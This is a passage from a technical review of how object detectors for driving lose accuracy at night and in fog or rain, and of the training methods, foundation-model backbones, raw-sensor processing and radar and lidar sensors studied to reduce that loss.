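The mix of objects on the street differs between day and night. Wang and colleagues list the number of labelled boxes in each class, and dividing these counts by the number of video frames gives 1.9 pedestrians per frame by day and 0.9 at night. Trucks fall from about 1.0 to 0.3 per frame, while cars fall only from 9.1 to 7.4.

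The number of pedestrians per frame affects average precision for that class, even though mAP gives every class equal weight. Suppose a detector always finds half of the pedestrians and produces 0.2 false pedestrian boxes per frame. By day it produces 0.95 correct boxes per frame, so its precision is 83%. At night, when there are fewer pedestrians, it produces 0.45 correct boxes per frame and its precision falls to 69%, even though it recognises people just as well.

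Fewer people also means less crowding, which makes detection easier. When boxes overlap heavily, detectors keep only one, because they usually show the same object. If two pedestrians are each 40 pixels wide and stand 10 pixels apart in the image, their boxes have an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.6, and a detector that deletes boxes above an overlap of 0.5 will report only one person. Emptier streets can therefore lower precision while raising recall, so the net effect on the score isn't obvious.

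The lower count of pedestrians at night may be partly due to labelling, because annotators may overlook people who are hard to see, such as someone in a dark coat. If a detector finds an unlabelled person, the evaluation counts a false detection, but it does not penalise a detector that misses the same person. Missing labels would therefore put detectors that work well in the dark at a disadvantage.

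Object size affects the score more than anything in the day and night comparison. Wang and colleagues' day-trained detector scored 4.9 on small objects at night, 16.2 on medium ones and 35.6 on large ones, using the stricter average over overlap thresholds. The night-trained detector had a similar spread by day, from 5.4 on small objects to 40.3 on large ones. A test set with more distant traffic or a wider camera lens will therefore produce a lower score in any light.

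Rare classes can distort the average too. The BDD100K night test has 107,531 car boxes but only 130 motorcycles and 63 trains, and every detector that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on trains. Leaving trains out would raise the day-trained detector's strict average from 17.8 to 20.4, a larger gain than any of their training methods produced.

Labelling conventions probably explain the most extreme result in the Waymo test. On BDD100K, the front-left detector scored 19.4 on vehicles, 10.1 on pedestrians and 0.7 on cyclists, whereas the front-trained detector scored 29.1 on cyclists within Waymo. The test seems to treat BDD100K's "riders" as cyclists, since its 737 cyclists exactly match the number of riders under BDD100K's own classes, which label bicycles separately.

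If the Waymo boxes enclose the bicycle as well as the person, a rider's box of 40 by 80 pixels might lie inside a detector's box of 80 by 110, with an overlap of 3,200/8,800, or 0.36. The benchmark would then record one miss and one false detection even though the detector found the cyclist, and changing the style of the training images would not fix this.

The country matters most for detectors that estimate distance. A detector with a single camera has to judge distance partly from an object's usual size, and American cars are on average larger than German ones. A detector that has learned that cars are 1.8 metres wide will place a 2.0-metre-wide car at 45 metres when it is actually 50 metres away, even if the brightness, contrast and texture of the images are unchanged.

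In Fan and colleagues' Cityscapes experiments, NP recovered much less of the lost performance on BDD100K than on Foggy Cityscapes. Differences in objects, sizes and labels may help explain this.

### Separating harder images from unsuitable training

A detector trained on the target domain makes it possible to divide the gap into two parts. Let *P* with two subscripts be a score, where the subscripts stand for the training and test domains, S for source and T for target. Then

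$$P_{SS} - P_{ST} = (P_{SS} - P_{TT}) + (P_{TT} - P_{ST})$$

The difference between *P*<sub>SS</sub> and *P*<sub>TT</sub> measures how much harder the target images are, even for a detector trained on such images. Lost information, smaller objects and crowding contribute to it. The difference between *P*<sub>TT</sub> and *P*<sub>ST</sub> measures how much performance on target images is lost by training on the source domain instead, and it includes the effect of style overfitting.

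Wang and colleagues list results on Foggy Cityscapes for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. In fog, the detector scored 25.6 mAP50 when trained on clear images and 48.6 when trained on labelled foggy ones. The score rose from 33.8 to 52.3 for people and from 39.6 to 73.8 for cars. The clear and foggy images have the same scenes and boxes, so the 23-point gap in mAP50 comes almost entirely from the difference in appearance between the training images and the test images.

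Without training on foggy images, Fan and colleagues' detector came within 2.3 points of the one trained on them. Most of the 12 points that NP+ left unrecovered on Foggy Cityscapes therefore seem to be lost because the fog hides information, such as distant cars. This estimate is rough because the backbones differ, and a better detector might extract more from the foggy images.

For real nights or a new country, the same calculation gives at most an upper limit on the effect of style. A detector trained on BDD100K's night images learns how they look, but also how large the objects usually are, which classes are common and how the annotators draw boxes. BDD100K also has 1.82 million training boxes by day and only 895,000 at night, so a night-trained detector could score lower partly because it has fewer examples.

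Collections of real bad-weather images have a different limitation. In *C2FXNet*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on everyday photographs that a neural network had repainted to look foggy or dark. They then tested it on RTTS, a set of 4,322 images of real fog, and ExDark, a set of 7,363 images taken in low light. The detector scored 63.7 on real fog and 71.1 on real low-light images, but only 54.2 on new repainted images, even though these most resembled its training data.

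Real weather is unlikely to be easier for detectors than simulated weather. The datasets contain different images, with about 4.3 cars per image in RTTS and 0.4 in ExDark. Without clear versions of the same scenes, the scores don't measure how much fog or darkness reduces accuracy.

ACDC, the set of real street images that Agnihotri and colleagues used, comes closer to a controlled test because it pairs images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with clear views of roughly the same places. This removes most of the difference in streets and cameras, though the cars and people still change between visits. A stronger experiment would also train a detector on each condition, using equal numbers of images, and compare objects of the same class and size under the same labelling rules. None of the tests on real weather or darkness described here does all of this.

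## Training experiments that try to remove the dependence on style

If a training method raises a detector's score on the same rainy-night images, what the method changed suggests what the original detector lacked. This inference is weak when a method changes several things at once, as the most successful methods do.

### More varied training images

In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection*, Danish, Khan and colleagues (2024) paired each clear daytime training image from the Diverse Weather Dataset with a randomly corrupted copy. The corruptions included noise, blur, JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and distortions of the image's frequency spectrum. They left out artificial weather to avoid training the detector on imitations of the test conditions.

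They then added a second step, alignment, which penalises the detector when its predictions differ between the two copies. A corrupted image can yield different proposals from a clean one, so the detector takes the proposals from the clean image and uses them for both. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + \alpha\sum_n \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, p'_n) + \beta\sum_n \lVert b_n - b'_n\rVert^2$$

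*L*<sub>det</sub> is the ordinary detection error. For proposal *n*, *p* and *b* are the class probabilities and box in the clean image, and *p*′ and *b*′ are those in the corrupted copy. The weights *α* and *β* set the strength of the two penalties. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. If the detector gives a proposal a 0.9 chance of being a person in the clean image and 0.6 in the corrupted one, with background as the only alternative, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

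The scores are mAP50 for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Fog | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Average of the four unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| With corrupted copies | 50.6 | 39.4 | 35.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 33.5 |
| With copies and alignment | 52.8 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 24.1 | 35.5 |

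The corrupted copies added 7.0 points at rainy dusk and 6.3 on rainy nights, but only 0.5 on clear nights. Danish and colleagues identify the rainy test scenes as BDD100K images with simulated rain, so the largest gains came on test images that were also digitally altered. The rainy scores also had more room to rise. Still, half a point on ordinary night photographs is a small gain for a method meant to reduce the dependence on style. Alignment then added 3.1 points on clear nights, its largest gain in any condition, so some of the night failures were recoverable, although more varied training images alone barely reduced them.

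The corrupted copies also made the detector more overconfident. Calibration error, the gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct, rose from 31.5% to 33.0% on rainy nights, and in some images the detector confidently reported cars and buses where there was only background. Alignment lowered the error to 29.3% on rainy nights and from 28.9% to 15.8% on clear ones. Lower calibration error would benefit a car that brakes for confident detections, but mAP50 doesn't measure it directly.

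The method seems to have made FCOS, a detector that works without a proposal stage, better in general without reducing its relative loss on real nights. With copies and alignment, its score rose from 40.8 to 53.7 on clear days and from 29.7 to 37.9 on clear nights, so its night score went from 73% of its day score to 71%. The relative loss did shrink in simulated rain at night, where the score rose from 31% to 39% of the clear-day score.

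Other ways of varying the images can reduce accuracy in the source domain. In the Cityscapes-C comparison in *GIFT*, repainting the training images in artistic styles raised the standard Faster R-CNN's average under corruption by 1.8 points but lowered its score on clean images by 5.9, close to the 6.2-point drop that Fan and colleagues found with the same method. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image with the original, raised the average under corruption by 2.7 points and lowered the clean score by the same amount.

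OA-DG, an object-aware method, is designed to preserve the objects when it mixes altered images. It raised the score under corruption by 6.4 points and the clean score by 1.2, so improving robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. But OA-DG also adds a term to the training loss, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Lee and colleagues obtained the best result here with an ImageNet-trained ResNet, an average of 38.3 over the four unseen conditions of the Diverse Weather Dataset. They first train one detector, the teacher, on clean images and freeze it. They then train an identical detector, the student, on corrupted copies of those images, shrunk to between 60% and 100% of their original size. An extra loss trains the student to produce features close to those the teacher produces from the clean image, both over the whole image and inside each labelled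 box.

This raised the clear-day score from 54.9 to 62.7 and the rainy-night score from 12.1 to 23.4. The corruptions included artificial fog, which weakens the claim that fog was an unseen condition, but the gain in fog was the smallest of the four. Shrinking the images may matter more, because it trains the student on small objects, which are hard to detect in any light. This could explain much of the gain on clear days.

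Danish and colleagues also ran a test outside driving in which the main change was the microscope. They trained a detector to find malaria parasites in images from an expensive microscope and tested it on images from a cheap one. With ordinary training, the detector scored 71.4 on images from the expensive microscope and 15.1 on images from the cheap one. Training with corrupted copies raised the lower score to 25.0, and alignment raised it to 35.9, so the cheap microscope had evidently recorded many parasites that the original detector missed. A new camera in a car could cause a similar failure, though probably a milder one.

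### Separating style from content

If style causes the failure, one could try to separate the features that describe the look of the image from those that describe the objects, and detect with only the object features. Wu and Deng tried this in the paper that introduced the Diverse Weather Dataset. In the *GIFT* comparison, their detector averaged 28.7 over the four unseen conditions, compared with 27.9 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. It scored 2.4 points higher than Faster R-CNN on rainy nights and no higher in fog.

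One reason for the small gain may be that a single source domain offers little guidance on where to make the split. If every training image shows daylight, the network never sees the same kind of street under two different styles, so it has to rely on some assumption about what style looks like in the features. A recent version of this idea shows how weak such an assumption can be. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection*, pass the features of the first layer through two small networks, one for style and one for content, and train them to minimise

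$$L_{\text{dis}} = |\mathrm{sim}(F_s, F_c)|$$

where *F*<sub>s</sub> and *F*<sub>c</sub> are the style and content features, averaged over the image, and sim is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is zero when they are at right angles. But suppose *b* is the brightness of the image, the style features are (*b*, 0) and the content features (0, *b*). They are at right angles for every *b*, and both contain the brightness in full. A second loss ties the style features to a text description of the source images, which makes them more likely to represent style, but it doesn't remove style from the content features.

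Zhang, Wu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming a perfect separation. They say this assumption fails in heavy rain or dense fog because the structure of the objects degrades too. Lee and colleagues say that a detector that discards the background loses useful context. For example, a faint shape on a zebra crossing is more likely to be a person than the same shape on a roof.

### Describing the night in words

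CLIP-Gap, the detector that missed a person in the rainy-night image at the start of this report, uses language to learn about other conditions. It builds on CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. A sentence about driving on a rainy night can therefore be used to shift the features of a daytime photograph towards that condition. The detector can train on the shifted features with the original boxes, without any night photographs.

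In the *GIFT* comparison, it scored 5.0 points higher than the ordinary Faster R-CNN in fog, 4.3 higher at rainy dusk and 4.5 higher on rainy nights, but only 1.1 higher on clear nights and 3.7 lower on clear days. As with the corrupted copies, most of the improvement came outside the clear-night photographs.

Danish and colleagues object that the sentences bring in knowledge of the test conditions. That makes comparisons with other methods unfair, but it matters less to a car manufacturer, who can easily name night, rain and fog in advance. Words also describe the general look of a scene much better than its fine detail, which is a more serious limitation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give local blur, noise patterns and damaged edges as examples. Their method lengthens its descriptions from a word to a phrase to a sentence, and adds a second branch that blurs the features and learns to restore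 them. It then trains the detector to pull the altered features back towards a typical example of each class.

### Adding unlabelled images from the target domain

Domain adaptation drops the requirement that night images stay unseen. Many of these methods use adversarial alignment, which works as follows:

1. The backbone processes a batch of labelled noon images and unlabelled night images.
2. A small extra network, the discriminator, looks at the features and guesses which domain each image came from.
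3. Training adjusts the discriminator to guess better, and adjusts the backbone in the opposite direction so that the discriminator guesses worse.
4. The ordinary detection loss on the noon images keeps the features useful for finding objects.

In effect, the backbone minimises

$$L_{\text{det}} - \gamma L_{\text{dom}}$$

where *L*<sub>dom</sub> is the discriminator's error and *γ* sets the strength of the alignment. If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than a coin toss. Danish and colleagues describe methods that align the features of the whole image and also those inside each proposal.

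Alignment aims to reduce the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it can increase another term, the smallest total error that any one classifier can reach. Suppose that 10% of the objects are trucks by day and 3% at night. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must predict trucks equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect by day then labels 10% of the night objects as trucks, so at least 7% of the night objects are wrongly labelled as trucks. Trucks are in fact much scarcer at night in BDD100K. Alignment is safe when it matches only the style of the two domains, but matching everything also removes differences in content that the detector needs.

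Teacher–student training uses the night images in another way. It starts with two copies of a detector trained on the labelled noon images. The teacher runs on an unlabelled night image, and its confident boxes, say those above 0.8, become provisional labels. The student trains on an altered version of the same image with these labels, and on the noon images with their true ones. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

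$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With these typical values, the teacher keeps about 37% of its original weights after 1,000 steps, so one bad batch can't change it much.

The weakness is in the provisional labels. If the teacher misses the woman at the junction, the student may learn that she is background, and the teacher's weights then move towards the student's. This problem would be smaller if detectors mostly confused one class with another, but the main failure of transformer detectors under changed conditions is missing objects. Danish and colleagues mention methods that select labels by the detector's uncertainty, but rejecting doubtful boxes doesn't supply the missing ones.

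The older adaptation methods are not clearly better than training without any target images. In fog, Fan and colleagues' detector outscored all nine adaptation methods they listed. Danish and colleagues trained a detector on everyday photographs and compared it with adaptation methods on three kinds of artwork. Without seeing any artwork in training, it scored 57.0 on watercolours and 32.2 on comics, against 53.8 and 29.7 for the best adaptation method, but it scored lower on clip art, with 38.5 against 41.6. The newest method in that comparison dates from 2021, so we can't judge current methods from it. Danish and colleagues also point out that adaptation requires new images and new training for every target domain. A company with cars on the road can easily collect unlabelled night footage, but footage of freezing fog at night may be harder to get.

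One-shot style adaptation uses only one target image. For example, adaptive instance normalisation can give every noon image the channel statistics of one night photograph. But if a white lorry fills half of that photograph, the statistics will be too bright for a typical night scene, and so will the images used to train the detector.

### Computer-made weather

Another group of adaptation methods alters labelled daytime images to look like the target domain and reuses their bounding boxes. Danish and colleagues cite several that use CycleGAN, an image-translation network. Driving world models, networks that generate video of driving scenes, could extend this to whole drives in synthetic weather. This is appealing because every generated frame could keep the labels of a real one.

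The inherited labels could also be wrong. If the generator starts from a clear frame and erases a pedestrian but her box remains, the detector learns to report pedestrians that aren't visible. The generator might also draw a pedestrian plainly where a real camera would record only noise, so the detector would train on nights far easier than real ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that detectors can overfit to a limited set of synthetic styles, which would replace one style dependence with another. A company's claim that its generated rain looks real doesn't rule out these problems. A useful test would compare two detectors on real rainy nights, one trained with the generated video and one without.

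The test data in this field has the same weakness. Besides the simulated rain in the Diverse Weather Dataset, researchers use Rain Cityscapes, which *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes as Cityscapes images with added streaks and haze. A detector trained on one kind of simulated rain and tested on another could score well even if neither set included images taken through a wet lens.

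*Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) calls training on diverse weather the most effective approach, but argues that the amount of data it needs becomes impractical. The paper instead uses DINOv2, which was pre-trained on 142 million images.

### What the foundation models added

The largest gains on the Diverse Weather Dataset come from changing the backbone. The next table gives mAP50 scores from *GIFT*, except for the second row, which comes from Lee and colleagues. "Frozen" means that training on the clear daytime images adjusted only the detection head (the stages that turn features into boxes) and not the backbone. The last four detectors use the same transformer head.

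| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Average of the four unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 62.7 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 23.4 | 38.3 |
| Frozen EVA02 | 63.0 | 38.8 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 40.0 |
| Frozen SAM | 69.7 | 52.9 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 28.8 | 46.2 |
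| Frozen DINOv2 | 71.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| GIFT (adjusted DINOv2) | 76.0 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 59.4 |

*GIFT* lists 33.5 as the best average for an older method, which makes the improvement to 59.4 about 26 points. The list omits the 35.5 of Danish and colleagues and the 38.3 of Lee and colleagues, and the improvement over the higher of these is about 21 points.

About three quarters of the improvement from 27.9 to 59.4 comes from switching to a frozen DINOv2 backbone, which was not trained on the clear daytime images. The ordinary detector and GIFT differ in both backbone and head, but *GIFT* also reports a frozen DINOv2 with a Faster R-CNN head, which averages 52.1. The new backbone adds 24.2 points, the transformer head adds 2.0, and GIFT's own adjustments add 5.3.

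Detection also improves for the most vulnerable road users. With a Faster R-CNN head, replacing the ordinary backbone with frozen DINOv2 raises the average score for people, riders and bicycles on rainy nights from 9.0 to 34.6, and GIFT raises it to 36.8. Results on clear nights also improve, by 19.6 points with the same head, so the gain isn't confined to simulated rain.

The new backbone provides less clear evidence about the cause, because it differs from the old one in size, architecture and pre-training, and because it stays frozen. Freezing alone probably explains little, since Fan and colleagues froze the first two stages of a ResNet and their detector still lost 36 points in fog. Comparing foundation models is more informative. SAM scores within 1.5 points of DINOv2 on clear days but 13.8 points below it on rainy nights, and EVA02 does little better than the ordinary detector on clear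 nights. All three are large and extensively pre-trained, so neither property guarantees that a detector will work in the dark.

### How GIFT adjusts the backbone

GIFT is based on the idea that pre-training arranges DINOv2's features well and that careless further training spoils this arrangement. It therefore tries to rotate the features as a group, keeping the angles and distances between them.

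The basic tool is the Householder reflection, which mirrors a list of numbers through a plane:

$$H = I - 2vv^{\top}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *v* is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the plane. In two dimensions, the reflection with *v* = (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). A second reflection with *v* = (0.71, 0.71) turns that into (−4, 3), which is the original vector rotated by 90 degrees. The same two reflections turn (4, 3) into (−3, 4). Both vectors still have length 5, and their inner product, which measures how well they match, is 24 before and after.

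GIFT combines six such reflections into a rotation *R* and applies it to weight matrices in the last 16 blocks of the network, in the layers that compare different patches of the image. The new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \mu\, g \odot (RW - W) + \lambda\, SW$$

where *W* is the frozen original. The middle term moves the weights towards the rotated version, with *g* and *μ* controlling how far, and the last term strengthens or weakens individual channels. Training learns the reflections and all of these factors, a total of 0.52 million numbers, while the original weights stay fixed. With *μ* and *g* equal to 1 and *λ* equal to 0, the formula gives the exact rotation *RW*.

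The experiments in *GIFT* only partly support its conclusion that preserving the geometry is crucial. On Cityscapes-C, the exact rotation raised the average score under corruption from 29.3 for the frozen backbone to 34.2, but each departure from strict preservation raised it further. The partial rotation, which no longer preserves all angles and lengths, scored 37.6, and the full method, which also rescales channels, scored 43.5.

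Comparison with other methods also suggests that preserving DINOv2's feature correlations does not determine performance in new conditions. *GIFT* measured how much three methods changed the correlations between DINOv2's feature channels. The change was 0.081 for GIFT, 0.11 for LoRA (a common way of fine-tuning large models with few extra weights) and 0.19 for Cauvis (which adds learned prompts meant to suppress misleading correlations). Cauvis changed the correlations most, yet it averaged 57.5 on the Diverse Weather Dataset, compared with 54.9 for LoRA.

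As on Cityscapes-C, most of GIFT's benefit seems to be better detection in general, since it added nearly as much on clear days (4.8 points) as in unseen conditions (5.3). The choice of six reflections and 16 blocks also calls for some caution, because the main text justifies both settings by their scores on the four unseen conditions, even though *GIFT* says in a footnote that it fixed all settings in advance without target data.

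SoMA, another method for adjusting foundation models, changes only the minor components of each weight matrix. With the transformer head it averaged 54.3, almost the same as the frozen backbone. With a Faster R-CNN head it averaged 35.6, far below the frozen backbone's 52.1. Its clear-day score with that head was 49.3, lower than an ordinary Faster R-CNN's, which suggests that something went wrong in that training run. The 35.6 average is therefore not good evidence about style.

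### Has DINOv2 already seen the night?

One explanation for the results is that DINOv2 has learned features of people and cars that hardly depend on style. Another is that its 142 million training images already include many photographs taken at night and in the rain. In that case, the four "unseen" conditions are new only to the detection head, and the results are weak evidence of how the detector would handle a condition that is also missing from DINOv2's training images.

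Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the second explanation for a related case. CLIP recognises objects in drawings and paintings surprisingly well, which many researchers took as a sign that it generalises beyond photographs. The team labelled 19,000 images from a web collection of about 200 million and trained a classifier on them to recognise photographs and artwork. They used the classifier to extract 57 million images, almost all of them natural photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on these and another on 57 million random images from the same collection.

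A version of CLIP trained only on photographs and one trained on both photographs and artwork did about equally well on photographs. On artwork, the photograph-only version classified 17.8% of the images correctly and the mixed version 39.6%, so more than half of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to artwork came from having seen artwork in training. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with artwork raised the score to 40.8%. The relative drop in accuracy from leaving out artwork stayed about the same for training sets between 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't make up for the missing artwork.

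The experiment leaves open whether the result holds for night driving. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count a picture as natural if it preserves fine texture, so photographs of dark, wet streets would mostly have stayed in the training set. They also tested CLIP on classification, not detection. They expect the same result in other domains but leave testing that to future work. Night photographs resemble day photographs more than pencil sketches do, so features learned from day photographs might transfer better. Some ability transferred even in their experiment, since 17.8% is far above chance and a model that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given score.

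The strictest version of the first explanation, that the features contain no style, is almost certainly wrong. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used CLIP's features to pick out foggy images from the ACDC collection. Across eight versions of CLIP and five scoring methods, the probability that a random foggy image got a higher abnormality score than a random ordinary one ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, where chance would give 0.5. Differences in streets or cameras may have made the foggy images easier to pick out, but the features clearly contain information about more than the objects. *GIFT* found something similar in DINOv2, where the size and direction of the feature channels varied considerably between corruptions while the correlations between channels stayed more stable.

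A weaker version is still plausible. Fog could shift the features in directions that the detection head doesn't use, so the head would still find people even though the fog is easy to detect in the features. The differences between DINOv2, SAM and EVA02 fit both this version and the second explanation. *Set Pivot Learning* (2025) reports that SAM was trained on a large segmentation dataset, EVA02 combined CLIP with reconstructing hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learned without labels from a curated image collection. The models differ in both training images and training task, and either could explain why DINOv2 does best on rainy nights.

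The most direct test would be to remove images of night and rain from the pre-training data, retrain the foundation model and measure how much of its advantage remains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method would work for this if someone labelled a few thousand images by light and weather, but retraining a model of DINOv2's size is expensive. A check that avoids retraining would use conditions that are rare in web photographs. In one test, *Bridge* (2026), another method based on foundation models, trains the detector on clear drone images and evaluates it in fog, darkness and extreme darkness. If most of the gain comes from having seen similar conditions in pre-training, foundation models should have a smaller advantage on these drone images than on ordinary street scenes.

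Until someone runs such a test, it seems safer to assume that exposure explains a good part of the result. A detector that works in common conditions such as rain is useful whatever the reason, but the reason matters for conditions that few photographs on the web will contain, such as stripes from a faulty power supply or the output of a new image processor.

### What a car could run

On a single desktop graphics card, GIFT processes 5.2 images per second and Cauvis 2.8. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres while GIFT processes one image and 5 metres while Cauvis does. The reflections need not slow down detection, since *W*<sub>new</sub> is a fixed matrix once training ends. The size of DINOv2 more likely limits the speed, as the LoRA version reaches only 6.3 images per second.

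Zhang, Gao and colleagues started with RF-DETR-L, a detector designed for real-time use, and changed only its training. They had found that such detectors rely on small parts of an object. Their method therefore assigns up to six queries to each object during training, instead of one, and records where in the image each query gathers its information. It then penalises pairs of queries that draw on the same places. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.6, and pairs with a similarity below 0.3 receive no penalty. One query might then use a pedestrian's head and another her legs, so the legs would still be available if glare hid the head. A further loss keeps the features of matching queries similar between the original image and an altered copy.

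The method raised the average over the four unseen conditions from 47.7 to 50.8 and the rainy-night score from 33.5 to 39.0. Most of the rainy-night gain came with the penalty on similar queries, which raised that score from 34.4 to 38.2. This supports the idea that the original detector didn't use some useful parts of the object. Style may still have played a role, because a style change can weaken the response to one part more than another.

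Zhang, Gao and colleagues also applied six existing augmentation methods, including Normalization Perturbation, to RF-DETR-L. The average scores all fell between 48.6 and 49.4, and scores on clear days barely changed. Normalization Perturbation had doubled an older detector's score in simulated fog, but it raised RF-DETR-L's score by only 0.4 points in fog and 1.6 on average. Either the stronger detector is already robust to most of the style changes that these methods imitate, or its remaining failures have other causes.

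The new training adds no computation when the detector runs, since the finished detector has the same structure as RF-DETR-L and needs the same 125.6 billion operations per image. RF-DETR-L needs the most computation of the nine real-time detectors compared. LW-DETR-M needs about a third as many operations and averages 41.8. The choice of hardware therefore limits how well a car can detect objects at night, even with identical training data. The improved detector still misses 24.5% of labelled objects in fog and 21.6% on rainy nights, compared with 8.2% on clear days.

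## Experiments with raw sensor data, radar, lidar and thermal cameras

However it was trained, a detector cannot find a pedestrian if the image contains no trace of her. Some of the missing detail may still be in the camera's raw sensor data, because the image signal processor (ISP) discards part of what the sensor recorded. Otherwise, the car needs another sensor, such as radar, lidar or a thermal camera.

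### Detection from raw sensor data

Raw data are the sensor's readings before the ISP processes them. They rise in proportion to the light and can have 16,384 levels, compared with 256 per colour in an ordinary picture. If a dark street uses only the lowest 1% of the sensor's range, it covers about 164 raw levels. If software reduces the readings to 256 levels before brightening them, only two or three of those levels cover the street, and a coat and a wall that differ by 20 raw levels can end up with the same value. Raw data avoid this loss, but they contain the same photon noise, so they can't help where the sensor received too little light.

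Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dark-ISP*, replace the ISP with a small network and train it together with the detector. Its first stage mixes four raw readings (one red, two green and one blue) into three colours, with weights that it adapts to each image and each pixel. The second stage brightens the result with a weighted sum of curves,

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{8} C_k\, f_k(x)$$

where *x* is a value between 0 and 1, the *f*<sub>k</sub> are fixed curves and the network chooses the weights *C*<sub>k</sub> for each pixel. Most of the curves bulge upwards, which stretches the shadows. A curve such as 2*x* − *x*², for example, raises 0.05 to about 0.10 but 0.90 only to 0.99. The detection error drives the training of both stages, so the network learns to make pictures that suit the detector.

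Guo and colleagues tested the method on LOD, a set of 2,230 low-light images from a Canon still camera, and on COCO photographs they converted into simulated dark raw data. The table gives mAP for a RetinaNet detector. LOD and COCO use different scoring rules, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Ordinary ISP, reduced bit depth | Ordinary ISP, full raw data | Dark-ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
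| LOD, ResNet-18 backbone | 55.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| LOD, ResNet-50 backbone | 59.1 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Simulated dark COCO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 23.1 |

With the larger backbone, full raw data added 8.2 points on LOD and the learned processing added another 3.1. On simulated COCO, full raw data added almost nothing, possibly because the simulation starts from finished 8-bit photographs, which have already lost the finer brightness levels. On NOD, another set of real night images, Dark-ISP raised the score from 28.3 to 31.5 for a Sony camera and from 27.4 to 29.9 for a Nikon. Each camera has its own training images, so these results don't show whether a detector trained on one would work with the other.

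Raw data also have their own style, which a detector can overfit to. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, collected AODRaw, a set of 7,785 raw images with matching ordinary pictures, in nine combinations of light and weather. A detector trained on the ordinary pictures scored 34.0 on such pictures and 28.0 on raw data. One trained on raw data scored 34.8 on raw data and 21.2 on ordinary pictures. Both formats had the same scenes and boxes, so most of these drops come from the change in format.

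The detector with raw input scored 34.8, only slightly more than the 34.0 of the detector that used finished pictures. It gained 3.2 points in rain, 1.2 in fog and only 0.6 in low light, where raw data should help most. It also needed pre-training on simulated raw images to outperform the other detector. With pre-training on ordinary photographs, it scored 33.7.

*ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a larger gain on AODRaw by changing the detector's first layer. The new layer processes green separately from red and blue, because green readings tend to be stronger in dark areas while red and blue are slower to saturate in bright ones. It then combines the two according to a map of local brightness. A Cascade R-CNN detector scored 18.4 on ordinary pictures, 18.1 on plain raw data and 23.3 with ILLRAW. But ILLRAW's gain over ordinary pictures was larger in clear daylight (5.7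 points) than in low light (4.8 points), so most of it seems to be better detection in general.

Wang, Liang and colleagues also found that a transformer detector scored 20.5 on plain raw data and 16.6 on ordinary pictures. However, they took the 16.6 from Li and colleagues, who trained for 100 epochs instead of 25, so the difference may not come from the raw data.

In their table, the detector scores 58.5 on LOD with plain raw data and 59.4 with ordinary pictures, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found with the same type of detector. The benefit of raw data evidently depends a great deal on how researchers prepare the data and train the detector. LOD has only 430 test images, and none of these tests used a camera in a moving car.

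### How the other sensors measure the street

A car radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the car. The radar used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they hardly scatter the waves, and radar doesn't need daylight. Heavy rain and snow can weaken the echoes. The main problem is resolution. This radar separates directions one degree apart, or 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. A pixel of the colour camera on the same car covers about 2 centimetres at that distance. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, but waves that bounce off several surfaces can still produce echoes where there is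 no object.

Lidar measures distance precisely by day and night by timing the return of laser pulses. Fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If a share *t* of the light gets through in one direction, as in the fog formula for cameras, the lidar echo keeps only *t*². In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast in a daylight photograph, but its lidar echo is only 5% as strong as in clear air. Raindrops, snowflakes and fog droplets also reflect the laser, which creates false points close to the car. Bijelic and colleagues reported a lidar range of 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. Lidar points also become sparser with distance. One of their lidars has scan lines 0.4 degrees apart, so only about five lines cross a person 50 metres away.

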